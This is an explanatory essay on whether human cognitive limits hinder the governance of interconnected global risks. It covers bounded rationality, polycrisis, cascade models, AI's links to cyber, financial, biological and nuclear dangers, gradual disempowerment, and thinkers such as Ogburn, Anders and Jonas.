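# Human cognitive limits and the governance of interconnected global technological risks

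## The question and the terms it needs

Artificial intelligence, biotechnology, nuclear weapons and digital infrastructure can all do harm across borders, and trouble with one can cause or worsen trouble with another. To govern these dangers, people have to perceive them and institutions have to respond. Some writers doubt that human minds are capable of this. In *Escaping the Global Complexity Trap*, the structural biologist Carl Pabo argued that experts each understand part of the global technological system, but that nobody, whether scientist, voter or head of government, understands all of it. The opinion service Project Syndicate published the essay in January 2020, and the South African newspaper Mail & Guardian reprinted it that year as *Escaping the complexity trap we set ourselves*.

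Pabo studied how proteins bind to DNA before giving up a tenured post at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to work on human thought and the human future. His argument starts from the side effects of technology. The Haber-Bosch process, which turns nitrogen from the air into fertiliser, raised harvests, but the runoff polluted waterways. Manufacturers replaced the refrigerants that had damaged the ozone layer with hydrofluorocarbons, which turned out to be dangerous greenhouse gases. Antibiotics saved hundreds of millions of lives but also bred resistant bacteria. Pabo argued that computers make such surprises harder to handle because the parts of the system become smarter, react to one another faster and connect worldwide. He proposed checks when a technology first comes into use, and some way of making developers compensate everyone else for the burdens they impose, including the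 time and attention that each new problem takes up.

In a later essay, *How Complexity Threatens the Social Contract*, Pabo wrote that governments acquire problems faster than they solve them, and listed about forty facing the United States. The list is weak evidence of a mismatch between minds and problems, because it includes gerrymandering, the drawing of electoral districts to favour one party, which persists because the politicians who do it understand it well. In *Cognition, Complexity, and Humanity2050.org*, which introduced the institute he ran from August 2017 to June 2023, Pabo also remarked that nobody knows who is in charge of the planet. That is a gap in authority, which clearer thinking alone would not fill. His essays offer examples but no measurements, so they are more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for supporting them.

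### Three claims

Pabo's worry contains three claims, and researchers can test each one separately.

The first is that people misperceive connected risks by misjudging the size or speed of a danger or by missing the connection. This would be false if people who had the facts usually judged such risks about right.

The second is that people cannot manage these risks even when they perceive them. This does not follow from the first. A homeowner may have no idea how likely a flood is and still be well insured, because an insurer worked out the odds. A government may see a danger clearly but lack the means to do anything about it.

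The third is that technological capability grows faster than collective awareness, and that this worsens policy. Collective awareness here means how widely publics, experts and officials notice a danger, understand it and treat it as a priority. The claim joins a comparison of speeds to a statement about cause, and the comparison could hold while the causal part failed. A small, well-informed agency might act years before the public hears of a problem, and a thoroughly alarmed public might demand a useless law. (The "pacing problem" of legal scholars is a neighbouring idea, which compares technology with the law instead of with awareness.)

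Philosophers of the nuclear age made a similar argument decades ago, that people had built weapons whose effects they could not fully imagine. More recently, *Mitigating Societal Cognitive Overload in the Age of AI* (2025) treats overload across a whole society as a barrier to governing AI, and argues that societies must reduce it before they can govern AI effectively. The paper also allows that AI may have the opposite effect, forcing societies to face questions about fairness, inequality and survival that they had long put off.

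### Words for the limits of the mind

A cognitive limit is a bound on what a person can notice, hold in mind, infer or imagine, whatever their motives. So someone who could see a danger but prefers not to look has not reached a cognitive limit.

The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon introduced the term *bounded rationality* in the 1950s to argue against the perfectly rational person of economic theory, who knows every option, foresees every consequence and calculates the best choice. Real people have limited time, knowledge and ability to calculate. Gregory Wheeler's *Bounded Rationality*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, repeats Simon's example that a player who wanted to work out chess exhaustively would have to evaluate more positions than there are molecules in the universe. So people settle for an option that is good enough. A driver looking for a parking space, for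 example, takes the first one within a tolerable walk instead of surveying every street.

A *heuristic* is a rule of thumb for making a judgement or decision. A fielder running for a high ball, for example, can reach it without calculating its path by adjusting her speed so that the angle of her gaze stays constant.

A *bias* is an error that leans consistently in one direction. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too heavy is biased, while one whose readings vary at random is noisy. The difference matters in groups because averaging many people's guesses cancels much of the noise but doesn't remove a bias they share. Heuristics can produce biases. For example, people often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, so someone who has just watched footage of a plane crash overestimates the danger of flying.

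Psychologists disagree about how much this matters. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who began cataloguing such effects in the 1970s, judged people's answers by the rules of probability and logic and found errors. Gerd Gigerenzer objects that a biased rule can work better than an unbiased one. Ignoring most of the available information reduces the risk of mistaking accidents in a small sample for patterns, and in some tests rules that do this have predicted new cases better than standard statistical methods. His defence is strongest where a rule suits its surroundings and people can learn from repeated results, but global catastrophes offer few chances to learn this way.

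### Words for dangers

Disaster researchers divide risk into hazard, vulnerability and exposure. PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk* defines a *hazard* as a process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause harm. Ice on a doorstep is an example. *Vulnerability* covers the conditions that make people or things more susceptible to the hazard, according to the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (2017). Brittle bones, for instance, make a person more likely to be injured by a slip. *Exposure* means being where the hazard can cause harm. A postman who climbs the icy step every morning is more exposed than a householder who uses the back door.

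The Texas blackout of February 2021, recounted in *Updating Mental Models of Risk* (Issues in Science and Technology), had all of these. The hazard was a week of frost. The sophisticated grid was vulnerable because its operators had optimised it for typical Texan weather. Officials had disregarded warnings about winter storms. Millions of people lost power and hundreds died. The freeze also stopped four semiconductor plants, which worsened a worldwide chip shortage and so exposed manufacturers who had no connection with Texan weather.

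*Systemic risk* is the risk that a disturbance in one part of a system spreads until the whole system fails. For example, a lorry breaks down at a junction, the queue behind it blocks the next junction, and within half an hour nothing moves in the city centre. *Briefing note on systemic risk* (Sillmann, Christensen and colleagues, 2022) describes impacts that cascade within and across sectors such as health, food and infrastructure as people, goods and capital move between them. Some scholars use the term *polycrisis* when several global systems are in crisis at once and make one another worse.

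*Deep uncertainty* is a situation in which people do not know, or cannot agree on, the possible outcomes or their probabilities. A gambler with fair dice knows the possible outcomes and their odds, but parents choosing a school to prepare a five-year-old for the jobs of the 2040s cannot list those jobs, let alone assign them probabilities. A flawless reasoner with the same information would face the same uncertainty, so deep uncertainty is not in itself a sign of weak human judgement.

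### Complicated and complex systems

Airliners fly even though nobody understands every part of one, so Pabo's observation that no one grasps the whole is alarming only for certain kinds of system. The chemical engineer J. M. Ottino distinguished *complicated* systems from *complex* ones in *Engineering complex systems* (2004). His example of a complicated system is a luxury mechanical watch with about a thousand parts. A watchmaker can understand each part in isolation and reassemble the whole from them. The watch does not adapt, and a single key defect may stop it. A complex system adapts and organises itself without any central authority, and studying its parts may reveal little about how the whole behaves. Ottino's examples include ecosystems, the web and the American power grid. Engineers developed the components of the last two, but nobody planned how they would all connect.

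A jet engine is complicated in this sense. Maintaining one is complex, according to Safety Differently's *Complicated & Complex Systems in Safety Management* (2019), because it adds people, with their procedures, habits and conflicting goals, and accidents then tend to come from interactions more than from a broken part. An economy is complex for similar reasons. Arnold Kling argues in *Essay backup* that its many causes, feedback loops and unprecedented events keep economists from controlling it precisely. When a central bank raises interest rates, it is acting on people who have already changed their plans in response to its forecasts.

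Amaral and Lee (2006), in *Engineering Complex Systems*, explain the distinction in terms of method. Engineers can divide a flight to Mars into separate problems (radiation, weightlessness, landing), solve each one and combine the solutions. A self-sustaining colony on Mars would need an ecosystem, which exists only as a whole, so it cannot be divided this way. They cite Biosphere 2, a sealed habitat in the United States that cost $150 million. Eight people tried to live in it from 1991 to 1993, but the attempt failed because crop yields were low and oxygen fell by 25 per cent.

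A society can therefore handle a complicated system by dividing the work among specialists and combining what they know, but in a complex system this misses how the parts interact. The magazine Policy Options gives the example of a liver specialist who is completely confident about the liver while an interaction with another illness is the greater threat to the patient. This gives some support to Pabo's worry, but it does not establish that complex systems are unmanageable. Two proposed approaches would not require anyone to understand the whole system. Ottino reports work suggesting that designers can remove the chance of total ruin by giving up a little performance, and American Scientist's *Uncertain Times* recommends policies that work across a wide range of futures over attempts to forecast one.

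### Noticing, understanding, agreeing, acting

To respond to a danger, people must notice it, understand it, agree on what to do, and act.

Suppose five neighbouring countries run their waterworks on the same control software, so that one bad update could stop every pump in the region on the same day. After a minor update, the pumps at each plant stall for ten minutes. Five night engineers each log a power dip, but nobody compares the logs, so the response fails at noticing. If somebody does compare them, each utility learns of the fault and plans to borrow water tankers from its neighbours in an emergency. This is a failure of understanding, because the neighbours would need their tankers that day too. If everybody sees this as well, the governments can still fail to agree, because new software is expensive and a country that keeps the old version can borrow tankers from those that have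 paid to replace theirs. Each government therefore waits for the others. If they do sign and fund a treaty, the response can still fail at acting, because the region has too few technicians and most plants are still running the old software when the bad update arrives.

If every official in this story had unlimited attention and reasoned perfectly, but nothing else changed, somebody would compare the logs and nobody would count on tankers that will not come. But each government would still gain by waiting, and there would still be too few technicians. Only failures of noticing and understanding are cognitive in the strict sense, because only they would disappear if people had better minds and the same interests, budgets and powers. Warning systems, models and training may help with these failures. Problems of incentives and capacity call for cost-sharing, liability rules, staff, money or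 legal authority.

The geographer Jared Diamond described a similar sequence in *Why Do Some Societies Make Disastrous Decisions?* (2003). Groups may fail to anticipate a problem, to perceive it once it has arrived, to try to solve it, or to succeed when they try. For nearly a century the US Forest Service aimed to put out every fire by ten o'clock the next morning, because its officials failed to understand that small fires in dry forests burn off the fuel that feeds big ones. Mining companies in Montana, by contrast, understood their situation thoroughly, and they extracted the ore and declared bankruptcy before the clean-up was due. Diamond thinks failure to try is perhaps the most common of the four, and he attributes much of it to clashes of interest like the one in Montana. He also places psychological denial and short-term thinking in this third stage, so it includes both motives and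 cognitive limits.

Real cases seldom involve only one step. In the Harvard Gazette's *missed opportunities* (2014), Max Bazerman of Harvard Business School described people who see something odd, are busy, suspect that the truth would not make them happier, and do not inquire further. Asked whether such a person failed to notice or noticed and failed to act, he said the answer was "often somewhere in the middle". The accident at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan is a mixed case on a larger scale. In *Classifying global catastrophic risks*, Avin, Wintle and colleagues (2018) blame the conflict of interest of authorities that both supervised and promoted the nuclear industry, and say groupthink made matters worse. Training in judgement might have reduced the groupthink but would not have removed the conflict of interest.

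### What each kind of evidence can show

Laboratory experiments can isolate an error because the experimenter fixes the facts and knows the right answer. In Kahneman and Tversky's taxi problem, 85 per cent of a city's cabs are Green and 15 per cent Blue, and a witness who is right 80 per cent of the time says that the cab in an accident was Blue. Most people put the chance that it was Blue at about 80 per cent. The standard answer is 41 per cent, because out of 100 cabs the witness would correctly call 12 Blue and wrongly call 17 Blue, and 12 is 41 per cent of 29. Wheeler sorts the objections to such results into three groups. The experimenters may have chosen the wrong standard, the subjects may have understood a different question, or the error may not carry over to other settings. The last objection has some experimental support. In another problem, people rate a detailed description as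 more probable than a vaguer one that includes it, but the share who did so fell from 77 to 27 per cent when a researcher asked about frequencies instead of probabilities. An experiment on individuals also cannot establish that a ministry with analysts, computers and months to think would make the same mistake.

Other kinds of evidence have different gaps. Theoretical arguments can identify how things could go wrong, but not how often they do. Surveys record what people say they fear, which may differ from what they would pay or vote for, and cannot settle whether the fear is justified. Forecasting records test judgement about real events by comparing dated predictions with what happened, though nobody can score a forecast of human extinction in the usual way. Case histories include the interests and institutions that experiments leave out, but historians write mostly about disasters. The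 National Academy of Engineering's *In This Issue* retells a wartime story about analysts who studied bullet holes in returning bombers to decide where to add armour. Their sample lacked the planes that mattered most, which were the ones that had not come back. Case histories instead lack successes, since dangers that somebody noticed early and quietly fixed leave few records. Decision analysis works out which policy follows from stated assumptions and values, and is only as good as those assumptions. Trials of remedies can establish that a method improved people's judgement on the questions in the trial, which usually have answers within months. It is much harder to test whether the improvement would last in a cabinet meeting about an unprecedented danger.

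## How technological risks reinforce each other

Researchers have proposed several explanations of how trouble in one system spreads to others. Most are theories illustrated with past cases, so they can show how technological dangers might combine, but not how often they will.

### Stresses, triggers and crises

*Understanding polycrisis*, a 2025 review, starts from work by researchers at the Cascade Institute in Canada. They call entangled crises a global polycrisis only if the crises together make humanity's prospects significantly worse.

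In the institute's model, a crisis in any one system arises from stresses and a trigger. Stresses are pressures, such as mounting debt or a warming climate, that build up over years and weaken whatever keeps the system stable. A trigger is a sudden event, such as a bankruptcy or an invasion. The usual picture is a ball in a bowl. Stresses make the bowl shallower, so a trigger that would once have only rocked the ball now knocks it over the rim. The crisis is the harmful period between the ball leaving the bowl and settling somewhere else.

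Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks around the world had bought opaque securities based on overvalued housing and had come to depend on one another's balance sheets. With these stresses in place, the collapse of the investment bank Lehman Brothers triggered the crisis. It ended when central banks rescued large commercial banks and slashed interest rates. The world economy then settled into a new state of weak growth and very low interest rates, which lasted until the Covid-19 pandemic.

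Crises can become entangled in three ways. Two systems may share a *common stress*. An ageing population, for example, fills hospitals and shrinks the workforce. In a *domino effect*, a crisis in one system causes or worsens a crisis in another. The COVID-19 pandemic, for example, deepened inequality, and government spending in response to the pandemic pushed up prices. In a *feedback between systems*, a crisis in one system affects another system, which then affects the first. Economic turmoil may help nationalist leaders win power, and their governments may then trade and cooperate less with other countries, which worsens the turmoil. Feedbacks are especially hard to manage because it may be impossible to solve either problem without first solving the other.

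The model's developers also describe an error they call trigger fixation. During Canada's worst wildfire season on record, in 2023, several politicians blamed the fires entirely on lightning and careless campers and ignored the warming that had dried out the forests. This mistake could come from a cognitive limit, since a sudden event is easier to notice than a slow change, but a politician who would rather not discuss fossil fuels also has a motive for making it.

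*Understanding polycrisis* objects that it is hard to say when a society or ecosystem has left its equilibrium, because both are always changing. It dates a crisis from when risk is high and decisions are urgent, whether or not harm follows. By this definition, the 1962 confrontation over Soviet missiles in Cuba was a crisis even though it did not end in war. The earlier date is more useful for policy because people can still prevent the harm.

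### Why a shock can do outsized damage

Global catastrophic risk is the risk of an immense loss of life or well-being worldwide, and a common benchmark is the death of a tenth of humanity. Early work mostly listed hazards, such as asteroids, pandemics and nuclear war. More recent work also covers what happens after a hazard strikes, and adds vulnerability, amplification and latent risk to the analysis.

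*Amplification* is the process by which a system turns a shock into harm much larger than the shock's direct effect. It happens only after a hazard strikes, unlike vulnerability, which is a standing property of the system. In March 2021 a container ship, the Ever Given, blocked the Suez Canal and cost billions of dollars in lost trade. If smoke from a nuclear war cooled the climate and harvests failed, people could starve in countries that no bomb had hit.

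A *latent risk* is dormant until circumstances change. For example, governments might one day cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. If a war unrelated to the climate stopped the spraying, the planet would warm very quickly.

Three trends may be making the world more vulnerable. The first is rising connection. Airlines carried about 2 billion passengers in 2000 and more than 4 billion in 2019, and an infection can travel with them. But connection also lets a country with a bad harvest import food. Similarly, if a hundred ladders leaning against a wall are tied together, each is less likely to fall, but if they fall, they all fall at once. The second trend is declining diversity. The world relies heavily on a few staple grains, and a few companies and countries dominate their production. The third is dependence on technology. Most people now need industrial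 fertiliser and machinery to eat, and as older methods disappear, it becomes harder to go back to them.

On 19 July 2024, a small, unintentional error in a software update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled flights, and hospitals and banks lost access to their systems.

Incentives, as well as poor understanding, keep these trends going. A firm that buys only from the cheapest supplier saves money immediately, while its customers and neighbours bear part of the added risk. Its managers might fully understand this and still do it, unless a rule requires them to keep spare capacity.

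### Two calculations

Some features of connected risk are surprising even in very simple models. Suppose that each failure in a system causes R further failures on average. One initial failure leads to R more, those lead to R × R more, and so on. The expected total is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R), for R below 1.

| Further failures caused by each failure (R) | Expected total |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
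| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |

At R = 1 the sum grows without limit. Just below that point, small changes in R have large effects. Raising R from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the average cascade ten times as large.

An engineer who had seen only a handful of incidents in each system could easily think them equally safe, because most cascades are small in both. If the number of further failures each failure causes follows a Poisson distribution, the usual assumption for independent chance events, more than half of all cascades stop after one or two failures, whether R is 0.9 or 0.99. The average cascade size differs between the systems because of rare, very large cascades.

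Suppose a plant has three safeguards, and each fails on one occasion in 100. If they fail independently, all three fail together on 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 of occasions, or once in a million. Now add a shared cause, such as a flood or a bad software update, that strikes once in 1,000 occasions and disables all three. They then fail together about once in 1,000 occasions, roughly a thousand times as often. Adding a fourth safeguard would reduce that rate by almost nothing if the same cause disabled it too.

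People misjudge combined probabilities in experiments, but even a careful analyst could miss this problem. The shared cause raises each safeguard's failure rate only from 1 per cent to about 1.1 per cent. Detecting that difference by testing the safeguards one at a time would take tens of thousands of tests. Testing them together, or asking what they have in common, would be a better use of time.

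Both models are simplified. In the cascade, R never changes, but in reality it may rise as stresses accumulate and fall when people close airports or suspend trading. Every failure counts the same, although losing a large port matters more than losing a small one. The cascade can also grow without end, while a real system eventually runs out of parts that can fail. The safeguard calculation assumes planners know the shared cause and its probability, but under deep uncertainty they may know neither. Nobody has measured R for the world's technological systems, so these calculations show what is possible and are not forecasts.

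The sociologist Charles Perrow reached a similar conclusion about safeguards by studying accidents. His book *Normal Accidents* (1984) begins with the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve had stuck open, but an indicator light led the operators to believe it was shut, and they cut back the emergency cooling water that the reactor needed. Perrow argued that such accidents are "normal", meaning rare but to be expected, when a system's parts interact in ways nobody foresaw and the system is *tightly coupled*, so that one step follows another too quickly for people to intervene. Extra safety devices can make matters worse by adding interactions. Such systems also place conflicting demands on management, because unforeseen interactions require people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tight coupling requires strict procedures set from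 above.

Other researchers replied that aircraft carriers and air traffic control are complex and tightly coupled, yet have operated for long periods with few serious accidents. They credited this record to constant training and a habit of reporting small errors. Their examples weaken the claim that accidents are inevitable, but nobody can practise responding to an actual global catastrophe the way carrier crews practise the same operations every day.

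### Links between AI and other dangers

AI could make several other dangers worse. The evidence for the particular links ranges from documented events to plausible stories.

The link between AI and cyberattacks is among the best documented. An attacker who finds a flaw in a program may be able to break into every computer that runs it. In 2026, AI systems found many software flaws, as well as weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Defenders can use the same systems, so the overall effect depends on whether they repair flaws faster than attackers exploit them. It remains conjecture that an AI-assisted attack would black out a region and so stop its hospitals and factories, although the Texas blackout did stop factories.

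In finance, automation has already amplified a shock. On 6 May 2010, a large automated sale of stock-market futures helped set off a rush of selling by other trading programs. American share prices plunged within minutes and recovered most of the loss soon after. The programs involved were far simpler than current AI. In May 2023, a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon, apparently made with AI, spread online and share prices dipped briefly. A lasting crash caused by many firms relying on the same few AI models and selling at once is still hypothetical. Such a crash would be an example of the shared cause in the calculation above, since the firms' judgements would no longer be independent.

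Researchers have observed an AI ability relevant to biological risk, but they have not seen it cause harm. In 2025, scientists used AI models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and some of the designs worked in the laboratory. The claim that somebody will use such tools to cause a pandemic is a conjecture. That person would also have to obtain materials, produce a virus that infects people and release it successfully. AI advice might help with several of these steps or with only one.

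The nuclear link is the most speculative of the four. Computers have caused false alarms before. In June 1980, a faulty chip made American warning displays show Soviet missiles on their way, but officers checked other sources and found no sign of an attack. An AI system might likewise misinterpret sensor data, and if leaders relied on it to decide faster, they would have less time for such checks. AI might also help one country locate another's missile submarines, which are valuable because they are hard to find. A government that feared losing its submarines might be tempted to fire first, even if its rival could not actually find them.

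Competition puts stress on all these links. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) notes that states already compete over AI for economic and strategic advantage, and that AI companies have an incentive to resist some regulation. A government that understands the dangers may still hurry if it expects its rivals to.

### Slow accumulation

AI might also do its damage gradually. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts "decisive" risks, such as a sudden takeover by an AI system, with "accumulative" ones, in which many lesser harms wear down a society until it collapses. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises the harms in Kasirzadeh's accumulative scenario as manipulation, threats to digital and biological security, surveillance, loss of trust, economic disruption and violations of rights. In the polycrisis model, these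 harms would be stresses, and almost any event might be the trigger.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose influence over their institutions without any trigger. They observe that economies and states serve people partly because they depend on their labour, spending and cooperation. Wages and other payments for labour have made up about 60 per cent of American national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. If AI did most of this work, institutions would have less reason to keep people prosperous or to listen to them. Oil states are a partial precedent, because their governments depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them.

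The economy, culture and the state might weaken one another's safeguards. Companies that profit from replacing workers with AI could spend the money on lobbying and shaping public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades. The state could respond by taxing AI profits and sharing them out, but people who live on such payments and pay little tax would lose a source of influence over the state just when they most depend on it. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden.

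The lobbying, the rivalry between states and the politics of oil revenue have been observed, while the replacement of most human work and a loss of influence too complete to reverse are conjectures. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces the economic part of this path, in which widespread use of AI leads to job losses that leave people unable to afford basic needs. It places much of the remedy in managing how society adopts AI systems and ensuring that people's needs are met, rather than in the systems.

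If this argument is right, better judgement would not be enough to avert the danger. Kulveit and colleagues expect those who resist replacing people to lose out to those who do not. A company director could see the danger clearly and still conclude that holding back alone would ruin the company without preventing the harm.

Jedlička objects that both accounts include only feedbacks that increase the danger. They depict a society that slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition, although new technologies have often met with organised resistance. This is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss regulation and checks and balances and explain how these might backfire. But they give less reason to think that these responses would always fail, and workers who are losing their jobs can still vote and strike. Resistance may not have a calming effect, however. Jedlička thinks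 the expectation of very advanced AI could cause major upheaval before it arrives, much as a rumour that a bank is failing can cause a run on it.

### Why distant connections are hard to see

In 1972 the anchoveta fishery off Peru collapsed. Anchoveta are small fish made into fishmeal for animal feed, and the United States ran short of it. Some American farmers switched from wheat to soybeans, which can replace fishmeal, and this contributed to a shortage of wheat in other countries. Wheat buyers in those countries would have needed to know about the Peruvian fishery to foresee the shortage.

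*Telecoupled systems are rewired by risks*, a 2024 article by Miller, Dee and colleagues in *Nature Sustainability*, examines "telecoupled" systems, in which people and environments far apart depend on one another. It discusses three obstacles to perceiving the risks.

People lack direct experience of distant dangers. Reports may be in another language, and people tend to trust sources from their own community, which may not cover these dangers. People may leave the matter to officials, but agencies often have a mandate to watch for familiar local risks, and political leaders have some incentive to play risks down.

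The number and variety of risks strain people's attention. When people turn to a new danger, they are likely to give less attention to the others. They may also be good at judging only certain kinds of risk. A fishing community may understand storms and fish stocks very well but have little idea how to assess a change in foreign trade policy.

Complexity remains a problem even for someone who has all the facts. When the United States began to extract large amounts of oil by fracking, world oil prices fell. Nigeria then earned less of the foreign currency it needed to maintain its fixed exchange rate. Its currency lost value, and the country, which depends heavily on imports, went into recession. Predicting this would have taken knowledge of drilling technology, oil markets and monetary policy.

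People must also guess how others will react. During the food price crisis of 2007 and 2008, several governments banned exports of rice or wheat to protect their own citizens, which raised prices further elsewhere. Some may not have foreseen that other countries would do the same. Others may have foreseen it and still put their own voters first, which is a failure of coordination.

Awareness of a risk can also fade. Egypt depended heavily on Russian wheat until 2010, when a drought and an export ban cut the supply. It then bought from a wider range of countries, but Russia's share gradually rose again. Miller and colleagues compare this to people buying flood insurance after a flood and then letting it lapse. Egypt may instead have judged that cheap wheat was worth the risk.

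The article by Miller and colleagues offers more hypotheses than tests. *In an interconnected world, managing and perceiving risk is key, experts say* (Kuta, 2024) describes it as a type of paper meant to stimulate discussion. Miller and colleagues propose an experiment in which farmers would assess the dangers in an imaginary trade network. The researchers would vary the number and type of risks but keep the possible financial losses equal, so that any difference in the farmers' answers would come from perception. Some effects may not be harmful. People who feel in control of a risk tend to be too optimistic about it, so those who feel powerless in a complex system may judge it more soberly. The article is about fish, crops and oil, so applying its hypotheses to AI or biotechnology would also need testing.

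### Objections to the idea of polycrisis

Some critics find the term "polycrisis" too vague to be useful. *Have you heard about "the polycrisis," yet?*, from the newsletter Unpopular Front, asks whether it describes the state of the world or merely a mood. Cant (2025), in *The mirage of polycrisis*, makes a related criticism of the historian Adam Tooze, who did much to popularise the term. Cant argues that it is suited to describing many crises but does not explain where they came from or how they interact. Albert (2025), in *Capitalism, complexity, and polycrisis*, agrees with Marxist critics that writers on polycrisis have paid too little attention to capitalism as a root cause.

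The distinction between stresses, triggers and crises is a partial answer, because researchers can use it to decide what to look for. A single economic cause could also fit the model, as a stress common to many systems. But the model's supporters admit that they understand the connections poorly. The World Economic Forum's well-known maps of global risks, for example, draw on surveys of business leaders and experts. The lines between risks show which ones respondents expect to occur together, which does not establish that one causes another.

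Another objection is that people see connections that are weak or do not exist, especially when alarming news arrives every day. Real crises may also offset one another. In 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, a slowdown in China reduced demand for oil and helped hold down its price. The war gave Europe a reason to build renewable energy faster, and the European Commission proposed raising the target for 2030 from 40 to 45 per cent of the energy mix. Markets, central banks and voters counteract shocks, and a crisis can prompt cooperation and invention that no one would have funded in quiet times. Critics call responses that ease several problems at once "polysolutions".

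*Understanding polycrisis* recommends looking for more solutions that address several problems at once. Public libraries, for example, lend books, shelter people during heat waves and give jobseekers internet access. Its main counterargument is that shocks may arrive too quickly for recovery between them. In September 2017, Hurricane Irma damaged Puerto Rico's power supply but hit nearby islands harder, so emergency supplies went to them. Sharing the supplies worked well after Irma but left Puerto Rico short when Hurricane Maria struck two weeks later.

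Both sides therefore accept that connections can dampen shocks as well as spread them, and that connected systems often absorb small shocks better than isolated ones. They disagree about which effect is stronger when shocks are large. Most published diagrams of polycrisis show only the reinforcing feedbacks, so they can't be used to compare the two effects. The historical evidence is also inconclusive, because researchers who compiled 150 past cases of societies facing several crises at once found outcomes ranging from collapse to successful reform.

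## Arguments that human minds are outmatched by their technologies

Since the 1920s, several thinkers have argued that people do not, or cannot, adapt quickly enough to manage connected dangers. Their explanations include slow laws, limited imagination, poor foresight, and morals better suited to small communities.

### Laws that arrive late

The American sociologist William Ogburn published his theory of *cultural lag* in 1922. He distinguished a society's material culture, such as its machines and factories, from the laws, customs and institutions through which people adjust to it. He assumed that the parts of a culture depend on one another, so a change in one requires changes in others. He argued that material culture now usually changes first, because inventions accumulate, and that laws and customs are slow to follow. He concluded that a society that invents quickly will spend long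 periods under rules that suited earlier conditions.

Ogburn's most detailed case is compensation for industrial injuries in the United States. Under the common law, an injured worker had to sue and prove the employer negligent. This worked tolerably while most people used hand tools and accidents were rare. Railways and factories then made accidents common, and the courts excused employers if the victim or a fellow worker had been careless. Ogburn judged that the country needed automatic compensation by some point between 1850 and 1870, but most industrial states did not have it until about 1915. Assuming constant accident rates, he calculated that industrial accidents killed about 300,000 men between 1870 and 1910.

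Better minds would not have shortened this delay much. Germany had introduced workers' compensation in the 1880s, and Ogburn acknowledged that ignorance of the idea did not explain why America took longer. In his account, one obstacle was that the law would help one class but had to pass legislatures representing everybody, including those who would pay for it.

Critics called Ogburn's theory subjective because someone has to decide when a law should have changed before anyone can measure how late it is. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology* suggests that this was part of the theory's appeal, since social scientists could take sides on an issue while appearing only to measure it. Ogburn also asked whether culture had changed faster than human biology as well as human institutions, as Allport describes in his 1924 review, *Social Change*. Later arguments focus on the mismatch with biology.

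### Deeds too large to imagine

In *Reflections on the H Bomb* (1956), the German philosopher Günther Anders argued that people can now do things too large for them to imagine or feel, which he described as being "smaller than ourselves". He assumed that people's capacity to feel is limited. They have scruples about killing one man, fewer about shooting a hundred, and none about bombing a city, and they can mourn one victim but not a million. He also assumed that people normally hold back from terrible acts partly because they can picture the consequences. Since nobody can picture the consequences of a hydrogen bomb, this inhibition fails when the stakes are highest, and he concluded that the worst acts may be the easiest to commit.

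Division of labour makes this worse. Thousands of people help build and launch a bomb, and each sees only a small task, which they may perform conscientiously. Anders thought that nobody in such a chain could properly be called the agent. He called the gap between making and imagining the "Promethean gap", and Political Theology Network's *Technological Totalitarianism* applies the term to AI.

The premise about feeling can be tested by experiment. The step from feeling to action is weaker, because people can act on a calculation without feeling anything about its subject. An engineer can work out how thick a dam must be without grieving in advance for the ten thousand people downstream. Anders partly answered this objection by arguing that machines for weighing profits against losses treat every loss as finite, even the loss of the world. That is a good objection to some calculations, but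 not to a safety rule that forbids certain outcomes absolutely. Imagining the victims would also leave some motives unchanged, since a government that wants to frighten its rival may build bombs because it pictures the victims vividly.

Anders wanted people to stretch their moral imagination through repeated exercises. He wasn't sure this was possible, and thought people could find out only by trying. In *Commandments in the Atomic Age* (1957), he added that no specialist may claim a monopoly on the subject, because everyone is "equally incompetent" where the end of the world is at stake. This is reasonable as a claim about imagination or about who should have a say, but it is wrong about warning systems, which some people understand much better than others.

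### Effects that outrun foresight

The philosopher Hans Jonas saw limited foresight as the main human weakness. He made this argument in *Technology and Responsibility* (1973) and expanded it in his book *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979).

Jonas held that people are responsible for whatever lies within their power. In the past, that power did not extend far. A farmer's plough could not damage the Earth as a whole, and a decent person needed no science to know how to treat a neighbour. Modern technology has distant, cumulative effects that people often cannot undo, so each generation acts in conditions that no earlier one has experienced. Because knowledge of how to do things grows faster than knowledge of the consequences, people have become responsible for effects that they cannot foresee.

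Jonas concluded from this that people have a duty to find out what their actions will do, and to admit ignorance where they cannot. He also proposed a new moral rule, meant more for public policy than for private conduct, that the effects of people's actions must be compatible with "the permanence of genuine human life".

The gap between what people can do and what they can foresee comes partly from deep uncertainty, not only from cognitive limits. Jonas also went too far in calling the lessons of experience powerless. Climate scientists in the 1970s projected the warming of the next few decades fairly well, but people did not act on those projections, and emissions rose.

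One section of Jonas's 1979 book argues for giving bad forecasts precedence over good ones. Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith* quotes his argument that alarmists prophesy doom to prevent it, so it would be unjust to mock them when it does not arrive. This defence is fair to people whose warnings were heeded, but it applies equally to those who were simply wrong. Distinguishing them requires finding out what people did in response to the warning and whether it made a difference.

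### Morals for a small group

In *Unfit for the Future* (2012), the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu focus more on what people care about. According to the *Summary of Unfit for the Future*, human moral psychology is adapted to the small, close-knit societies with primitive technology in which humans have lived for nearly all of their history. People care most about the near future and a few people close to them, and respond poorly to the suffering of large groups.

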